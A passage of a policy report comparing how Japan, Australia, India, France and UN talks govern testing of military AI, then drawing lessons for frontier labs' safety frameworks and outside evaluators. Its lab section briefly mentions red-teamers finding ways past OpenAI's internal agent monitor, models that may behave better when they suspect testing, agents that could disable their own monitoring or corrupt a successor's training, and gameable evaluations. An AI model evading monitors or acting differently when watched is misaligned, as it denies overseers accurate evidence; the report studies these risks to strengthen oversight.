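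Some of the criteria are fairly specific. Under reliability, the reviewers check whether the project uses a variety of measures in its tests and whether, from early development onward, it has considered data that simulate real operations. Under operators' understanding, they look for steps to prevent excessive reliance on the AI. But the guideline sets no pass marks. For example, bias must not exceed an "acceptable level", which the project and its reviewers have to define.

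To show how a project could meet these criteria, the ministry added an appendix based on the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit. It suggests tools such as a nine-question survey of how much people trust a system and software that detects drift. These tools may therefore supply the evidence for an official review in Japan, although American teams don't have to use them. However, the appendix offers the toolkit only as an example, and it refers to the October 2023 guide, which the Pentagon has since revised.

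Low-risk projects skip both reviews. Their project offices assess themselves against the technical criteria at progress meetings, so these projects have the same weakness as the American toolkit.

It is unclear how binding the guideline is. Project staff "should comply" with it, but the ministry also wants them to apply it flexibly and decides case by case how to handle projects that had already begun. The guideline has no rule for a prototype that fails the technical review. If reviewers found just before operational use that a drone often mistook buses for armored vehicles, they would presumably object, but the guideline doesn't specify whether they could stop the project or only ask for improvements. The ministry left the detailed review procedures to other documents.

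The reviewers also work for the ministry that wants the equipment. The Japan Times identified this as a problem for objectivity and noted that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much data companies disclose. A reviewer can't judge training data that a company withholds as a trade secret. The contract terms in the Pentagon's manual are meant to solve this disclosure problem, and they would help in Japan too.

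The ministry is also under pressure to adopt AI faster. In September 2026 one of its officials warned that working with US forces would be difficult if Japan's couldn't keep up, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry still wants to keep humans involved, but a reviewer who thinks a weapon leaves people too little time to decide may now have to explain why Japan should accept being slower than the US.

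### Australia: from a contractor's plan to an accountable officer

Australia started with a set of tools. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Australian Department of Defence) grew out of a workshop and contains a checklist for developers, a matrix for recording ethical risks and how they are treated, and a template for a contractor's assurance plan. The plan applies to larger programs whose ethical risk is above a threshold.

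The assurance plan is the most useful of these tools because it can become part of a contract. The company explains in the plan how it will make sure its software meets the government's legal and ethical requirements. The department can use the plan to follow the company's progress and prepare for a weapon's legal review under Article 36. For the targeting aid in the British example, government lawyers will eventually need to know how often it mistakes civilian trucks for military vehicles. A plan agreed at the start could commit the company to measuring this while engineers can still change the design.

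The Australian method carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the government's views. In announcing it, the Australian Department of Defence (2021) described the workshop's suggestions as a starting point. iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* reported that the department was still reviewing the checklist internally. A case study applied the method to a tactical command system, but the system was "envisioned", so the exercise couldn't show whether the tools would change a real product.

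Australia's binding rules came five years later, in *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). The policy covers the department, the armed forces and the submarine agency, but the signals intelligence agency follows its own framework. It applies from research to decommissioning and explicitly includes frontier models.

The policy requires the use of AI to be lawful, follow five principles, and have controls in proportion to the risk. The principles are similar to the British ones and cover accountability, bias and harm, explainability, effects on people, and reliability and security.

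Its most concrete feature is the "Accountable Officer", an identifiable official who answers for an AI system at its current stage. This officer must:

- document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls;
- choose a suitable form of human control and make sure that users have the training for it;
- monitor and report on how staff detect and correct unintended bias or harm;
- pass on what is known about the risks before handing the system to another officer.

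Under the duty to pass on known risks, the official who buys the boat-finding software would have to record that it often misses wooden boats and explain this to the squadron's commander before handing it over. The commander could then tell analysts to search for wooden boats by eye. If a crew later drowned because nobody had looked, investigators could establish who knew about the problem and when, and officers who had delegated the work would still be accountable for it.

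The policy is weaker on evidence. It lists "robust Test and Evaluation" among the controls but doesn't set a method, confidence level or minimum score. An officer could accept the boat software with a recall of 70 percent, or 40 percent, as long as the paperwork gave the true figure. The policy provides for reviews after incidents, but it has no counterpart to the British rule that staff must halt a system when its risks become unacceptable.

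The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) described the policy as more like a statement of intent. That description fits the policy's testing requirements but is too harsh on its accountability rules, which an auditor could check by asking for the handover records. The national auditor and several parliamentary committees already oversee the department. These bodies could be important, since audits in the United States have supplied some of the best public evidence of whether AI rules are applied in projects.

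The policy's list of related documents doesn't include the 2021 method, and it is unclear whether contractors still have to write assurance plans. The policy and the method would work well together, because an officer who has to accept a system's limitations needs someone to measure them, and the contractor's plan could specify in advance who will do that. Australia's Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre could connect the two, since its functions include developing ways to check compliance.

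### India and France

India's military launched its framework, Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI), on 17 October 2024. The chief of defense staff and the head of the defense research agency were both involved in the launch (DRDO, 2024), so the framework has support from both users and developers of military AI. IndiaAI, a government website, describes the framework and its accompanying guidelines for the armed forces as pivotal to bringing trustworthy AI into critical defense operations.

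The Indian law firm JSA lists the framework's five principles as reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. The American, British and NATO lists have no separate entry for privacy, but all three include human responsibility. The Indian list does not, though other Indian rules may cover it. At the launch, the chief of defense staff also stressed resilience against an enemy's attacks. Demonstrating that resilience would take adversarial tests like those the American manual requires.

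India also has a Defence AI Council for strategic guidance and a Defence AI Project Agency to help implement it (Gowri, 2025). Either could enforce the framework, but it is not publicly clear whether either can reject a system that performs badly. JSA sees limited coordination and a lack of legal enforceability as weaknesses of India's military AI policies, and reports that experts have proposed a dedicated regulator. Internal orders could still bind the armed forces without a law, as they do in the UK.

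France's armed forces ministry set up a military ethics committee, which issued an opinion in 2021 on bringing autonomy into lethal weapons. The ministry opposes research and development of fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to the Japanese guideline's summary of other countries' policies. Like Japan's position, France's rules out one kind of project. The ministry would need other rules for testing a targeting aid whose operator makes the final decision.

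### China, Israel and the limits of public documents

It is less clear how China and Israel test and approve their military AI, although both have large programs. They may have strict internal tests, loose ones or different rules for each service. Even countries that publish some of their rules often keep their procedures secret. British staff, for example, use Part 2 of their ministry's directive, which is unpublished.

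Diplomatic positions are a poor guide to how China and Russia test military AI. Neither country is on the official list of governments that endorsed *A Coruña Declaration*, the 2026 summit text on responsible military AI (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). But India and the United States are not on it either, and the Pentagon has published far more detailed test rules than the summit did. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026, China supported the continued development of rules for new weapons technology, while Russia argued that existing law was enough and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Neither statement shows what engineers must prove before a weapon enters service.

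### The Political Declaration and the summits

None of the recent international texts on military AI creates a binding duty to test it. Several call for testing, and some governments have based their own rules on them.

The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy dates from 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by December 2024. Its ten measures largely repeat the Pentagon's principles. One measure calls on states to ensure "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within a system's defined uses and across its life, and to make sure that critical safety features haven't degraded in systems that keep learning. Another calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons. This resembles the American senior review but doesn't specify which officials or how many approvals are required.

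The declaration is not legally binding, so a state that endorses it and then tests nothing breaks only a political promise. Its influence is easier to see in national documents. Australia's policy expressly implements the country's commitments under the declaration and two summits. Japan's guideline reprints all ten of the declaration's measures and is meant to implement the ministry's own commitments.

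Governments have also held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The text from A Coruña, REAIM (2026), is the most practical about evidence. It invites states and others to:

- include testing requirements in their policies, doctrines and procurement;
- certify systems, where appropriate, against requirements that fit their risks and benefits;
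- link each system to the uses for which it has passed tests;
- conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons;
- keep audit trails and a way to report incidents.

Linking systems to tested uses would be a real safeguard. For instance, a unit with a model tested over desert couldn't use it over a town without new evidence. But under the text, each state decides how far to go. States are only invited to "consider" risk assessments, so a government could consider one, decide against it and still claim to have followed the text.

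Support has also fallen. More than 60 countries endorsed the Seoul text, according to RSIS (2026). Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed that summit's text, and the official list later grew to 45. According to RSIS, it was the first of these texts that neither the United States nor China supported, and it is unclear whether there will be another summit.

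### The decision in Geneva

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible international instrument.

The definition in these elements differs from the American one. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair recorded that the Geneva definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on the purpose engineers designed it for. A drone that could find and attack targets by itself would therefore probably be autonomous under the Geneva definition, even if its intended use made it semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

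The chair also clarified the phrase "specific group of targets", which resembles the phrase that causes problems in the American directive. It means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people responsible for the attack have themselves identified. A category of targets doesn't qualify if the weapon chooses which objects in it to attack. This supports the American rule against general types of target but doesn't settle how long a formation remains the same group after its tanks scatter.

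The elements are less clear about what evidence they require. Under an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), countries "should" test and evaluate autonomous weapons, including through realistic simulations, and review changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. The draft also prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. That ban would make testing necessary even without a separate testing rule because complying with it, like conducting a legal review, depends on knowing how a weapon behaves.

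The text changed before the experts adopted it. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair's summary of the result included measures to reduce risk and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects, but not testing, though the provision on testing may still have survived.

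The September text used "must" for legal reviews, as Turkey's representative noted on the day of its adoption. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the word only reflects duties each state already has, and that the elements create no new ones. This matters for Turkey because it isn't a party to the protocol that contains Article 36. If other states read the text the same way, it won't require any country to review a weapon that it didn't already have a duty to review.

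On 21 November, the convention's members gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument but postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The United States favored voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The Swiss government called the compromise a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

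Both reactions make sense. The experts now have a definition and a task, which they lacked for most of the past decade. But they decide by consensus, so one country can block a requirement for test evidence, and the drafters could finish in 2028 with a text that binds nobody. Even a strict treaty would cover only lethal autonomous weapons, leaving out most of the targeting aids, planning tools and office software that national rules must cover. National procedures will therefore still matter, whatever the Geneva talks produce.

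### The countries compared

| Country and instrument | Is it mandatory? | Who accepts or refuses a system? | What evidence does it require? | What happens after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, method of 2021 | No, unless a contract requires it | The method supports officials' decisions but does not replace them | Checklist and risk matrix, plus a contractor's plan for higher-risk programs | Depends on the contract |
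| Australia, policy of 2026 | Yes, for defense staff | The Accountable Officer at each stage | A record of risks, limitations and controls; testing without set pass marks | Review after incidents, but no compulsory halt |
| Japan, guideline of 2025 | Staff "should comply", with some flexibility | Review meetings inside the ministry; the project office for low-risk systems | Legal and technical criteria, with a variety of test measures but no pass marks | Cancellation after a failed legal and policy review; unspecified after a failed technical review |
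| India, framework of 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Evaluation against five principles; required scores unclear | Unclear |
| France, opinion of 2021 and ministry position | The opinion is advice; the ministry's position guides its own projects | The committee advises and does not approve individual systems | The position itself sets none | The ministry opposes developing fully autonomous lethal weapons |

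## What can civilian frontier labs learn from defense practice?

Companies that build frontier models, often called labs, publish more about testing their products than most defense ministries do. But each lab approves its own models and can rewrite its own rules. Defense organizations have tried several ways to restrain people who have these powers, and labs could copy some of these methods. Labs can also learn from defense organizations' failures, a few of which they are already repeating.

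### How labs limit themselves

A lab's main safety document is its framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the lab tests for and what it will do if a model has them. In February 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, listed frameworks from eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone without expert training make a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, calls for safeguards before release at its "High" threshold and also during development at its "Critical" threshold. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" serve a similar purpose. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

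Labs also publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and results. Anthropic adds risk reports, which assess the danger from its models as a group. It released a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. The report describes the exercise as practice for obligations the company might later take on.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, resembles an assurance case. Part of it deals with misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's main claims are that:

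- its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities";
- the misalignment it knows about will probably do little harm;
- severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely;
- safeguards would probably limit the harm if the models did misbehave.

Outsiders can challenge each claim in the report separately and, after an accident, check which one was wrong. Labs already do better in this respect than the responsible AI toolkit, because a Pentagon team that fills it in can keep its answers on its own computer.

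A California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, but the developers choose the thresholds.

### Approval that rises with risk

The British directive requires a more senior approver as a project's risk rises. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group advises and the chief executive or a delegate decides, whatever the level of risk. A board committee oversees the process. Anthropic reviews models before its own staff use them, which is a useful check, but a review doesn't by itself establish who must give approval.

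Suppose a lab has trained a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision. A product manager could approve a minor update. If the agent became good enough to find serious security flaws, the chief executive could decide whether to release it. At the next capability threshold, that decision could move to independent directors, who have less to gain from a quick release.

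A lab could adopt a table like this with almost no effort. There is little evidence that it works, since there is no public example of a senior British or American official refusing an AI system under these rules. Under the published British directive, the riskiest projects still go to a post whose holder left in 2025, so a lab should name a substitute for every approver.

### "Must" and "should"

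The British directive separates compulsory steps from good practice, and labs could easily do the same. The choice of verb can mark the difference, as in a recent agreement in which six companies "committed" to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 but will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date. Both words come from a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post.

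If a framework marked every commitment this way, an auditor could list the "musts" and ask for evidence of each. Staff would also know which steps they can't skip when a release is late. The British ministry weakened its version by letting projects "tailor" compulsory requirements that they judge impossible. A lab that wants a similar exception should specify who can use it, and should choose someone other than the head of the project.

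### Testers who do not answer to the builder

The Pentagon's operational testers work outside the program office and keep a set of test data that developers never see. Frontier labs have started to invite outside evaluators, but on very different terms.

METR's work with Anthropic includes several kinds of outside review. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's written argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get access like an employee's.

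OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot that it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for those two organizations.

| Evaluation in 2026 | What evaluators can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
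| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | The model for 10 business days, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| METR on the misalignment argument, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR on research speed, November | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact it, and METR could disclose that it had |
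| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced in October | Much of what an employee sees | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits, for a team of six over four months | OpenAI can redact and request delays, but Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Internal alignment evaluations, on site for six weeks | OpenAI can redact and request delays |

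The October review shows what an independent reader can add even with little access. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. That reason will weaken with each release as models become more capable. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

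A related problem affects an earlier review, in which METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR said it would have been less confident without the model's weeks of public use with no major incident. By the formula testers use, about 3 million uneventful sessions would support a failure rate below one in a million, and a popular model can reach that number quickly. But the calculation holds only if those sessions resemble the situations in which the model would do serious harm. The evidence also came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

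The clearest public case of independent testers getting a developer to close a gap comes from OpenAI rather than military AI. Two researchers, one each from the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several ways to do it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. The company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

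Funding is a harder problem. Congress funds the Pentagon's operational test office, so a program can't cut off the office's money if it dislikes the findings. But Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), though Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, although there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier.

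METR was not paid for its Mythos 5.1 evaluation. This removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because an evaluator that upsets a lab can still lose access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found widespread questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

The Pentagon's test office lost about half its staff through one memorandum, even though a statute protects its existence. Labs that want credible evaluators should therefore put several years of funding into a shared fund in advance and guarantee access for the same period. This would prevent a lab from quietly cutting its evaluators' staff, though it could still ignore their findings.

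Labs can also give less access than they promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but concludes that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

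### What a test result covers

A military test result holds only within the system's operating envelope. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2025 by arguing that its first risk assessment would also apply to future models "within a specified scope of applicability", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's August 2026 report instead has a coverage date of 15 July and includes an unreleased system, Model 2. By 22 September, METR had published evaluations of two newer models, so Anthropic was already adding to the models the report described.

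A coverage date shows which models a result applies to but not how people may use them. A drone camera does one task, but people may use a general model to draft a contract or debug a power company's software, so a lab can't list every task in advance. It can instead limit what the model has access to. For example, a lab could approve a coding agent for 50 engineers in a sealed test environment with no internet connection, and require new evidence before anyone connects the agent to the company's main servers.

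Defense organizations have published few results showing that stated limits prevented failures, but their reasoning is strong. For example, tests in a sealed environment reveal little about what an agent will do with real passwords.

Models also change during development, but outside evaluators have often tested only the final version, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only the lab's staff are using might also try to corrupt its successor's training.

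Labs can retest their systems more easily than the military can. A drone program can rarely afford thousands of test flights, but a lab can run thousands of automated trials of a coding agent overnight. Testing by expert attackers is slower and more expensive, so a lab needs a rule for when to use it. For example, the lab might run automated tests on every new version and bring in experts for a full review whenever the agent gets a new tool or its score on a hacking test rises by ten points.

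The Pentagon lets each program decide what triggers retesting. A lab should set its own triggers before training starts, so that nobody can pass off a major change as a routine update.

### Waivers and moving thresholds

Every organization makes exceptions to its rules, so it matters whether anyone can see them. The Pentagon must report waivers of its autonomous weapons policy to Congress, but there is no known public list of its Barrier Removal Board's decisions.

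OpenAI's 2025 framework contains something like a waiver. The company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it promises to acknowledge the change publicly. A lab could improve on this by adding an expiry date and substitute safeguards. For example, if a coding agent's security test were late, the lab could allow internal use for 30 days if an engineer approved every command. The lab would give its board and evaluators the record of the waiver, even if it published only a summary.

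A lab can avoid needing a waiver by changing the threshold. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research.

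Better evidence is a good reason to change a threshold, and the new one may be clearer or stricter. But Anthropic writes the threshold, judges whether its models have reached it and decides what happens next. Pentagon teams that use the toolkit have the same freedom. A simple protection would be to freeze a threshold once a model comes close to it, unless an outside evaluator agrees to change it.

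### A duty to stop

British staff must halt a project whose risks become unacceptable, though there is no public case of anyone doing so.

Anthropic's earlier policy contained a broader promise to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic dropped these unilateral commitments in February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists this among critics' complaints and summarizes the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a safety-minded company has much more influence over the industry if it stays at the frontier.

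A lab that stops alone loses customers and perhaps staff, while its competitors carry on and the danger to the public may hardly fall. The British rule is easier to keep because halting one drone project doesn't put the ministry out of business. But outsiders can't rely on a company's promise to stop if the company may continue whenever stopping becomes expensive.

The British rule suggests a narrower commitment, to suspend a particular use of a model when a particular safeguard fails. The lab could promise to cut the coding agent's access to the lab's main servers within an hour if monitoring stopped working, and to restore access only after someone outside the agent's team had reviewed the repair. The lab would lose a few days of work, but it could keep this promise even if no competitor made one. This narrower promise would not address the danger that the broader one was meant to address,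 that a future model might be unsafe in any setting. Only a rule that applies to all leading labs could address that danger without putting the first lab to comply at a disadvantage.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, companies signed a White House accord with four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates on 3 December. They met a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, also runs the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board.

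| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What the deadline leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor can see, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
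| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How demanding the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping its promises | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is much more specific than a principle such as "governable", and an auditor could test it.

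However, companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to check them against. NATO made a similar mistake when it told its bodies to follow a certification standard that it had not yet written and, as far as the public knows, never finished. The labs could avoid this by naming a fallback standard now. For instance, if a company had no standard by 31 January, its auditor would apply the strictest one that another signatory had published.

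Each company sets its own minimum, so six auditors could approve six very different levels of safety. A common way to report results would help even without a common pass mark. For example, every auditor could report how many attempts it took to get an agent past the company's controls.

The accord is also "nonbinding", according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The task force used stronger language in October, when it told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's goodwill, which matters to firms that sell to it. That pressure depends on officials continuing to care, and the Pentagon's record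 since January 2026 shows how quickly an administration can change its priorities.

### Where the comparison fails

A ministry usually buys its AI, so it can reject a bad product and spend the money on another. A lab that rejects its own model loses the cost of training it and perhaps months of sales. Labs therefore need independent approval more than ministries do. However, a lab already has all of its model's training data, while military testers often struggle to get such data from suppliers.

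Danger can also arise earlier in development at AI labs. A weapon in development usually stays on a test range, so a gate before fielding comes early enough. But labs give agents access to the labs' own code and computers long before customers see the agents, so a gate before internal use may matter more than one before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of the risks from such internal agents, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

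Defense practice also offers no way to deal with a model that recognizes a test. The Pentagon's hidden data stops developers from tuning a model to the questions, but a frontier model, unlike the boat-finding software, might behave better when it suspects that it's being tested. In its March review, METR feared that this had weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it noted some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. Labs will have to develop their own methods, perhaps by examining a model's internal workings or testing it in settings that it can't tell from ordinary use.

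Defense ministries keep secrets to hide weaknesses from enemies, while Anthropic said it redacted METR's November assessment to remove information that could help other AI developers. The redactions covered most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In October, METR had also seen examples, withheld from the public version of the risk report, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

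Defense partly solves this problem because GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general can read classified files and report to Congress, even if the public gets only a summary. Evaluators with employee-like access can read a lab's files, but they have no legislature to send their full findings to. A government body that could receive unredacted findings from every lab would fill that gap and could compare them without passing one company's secrets to another.

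### Would it slow useful work?

Many engineers would object that a procedure designed for aircraft can't keep up with models that labs update every few weeks. They would argue that it would delay useful products and that staff would get better at writing reports without making anything safer.

The defense record partly supports this. There is no public example of the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets changing a model, and the British ministry's own ethics advisers worried about box-ticking. Lab reports can also fall short. METR found the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report inadequate, even though it runs to more than 60 pages. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

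Civilian frontier labs should be selective about procedures. The red-team exercise at OpenAI took two people three weeks and exposed training runs that nobody was monitoring. A long questionnaire might take as many hours and find nothing. Labs should prefer checks in which someone tries to make the system fail, and reserve slow ones for models near a threshold. The British system works roughly this way, since low-risk projects never reach a minister.

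Gates are also meant to delay some releases. If testers find that the coding agent can disable its own monitoring, the lab should miss its release date. Amodei counts the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model among the company's costly decisions in favor of safety, so leaders sometimes accept such delays without a binding rule.

Labs could settle part of the argument by recording how long each review took, what it found and whether it changed the decision. Neither the Pentagon nor the British ministry has published such data. After a year, labs could drop the reviews that never changed anything, provided their evaluators agreed that those reviews had been capable of finding a problem.
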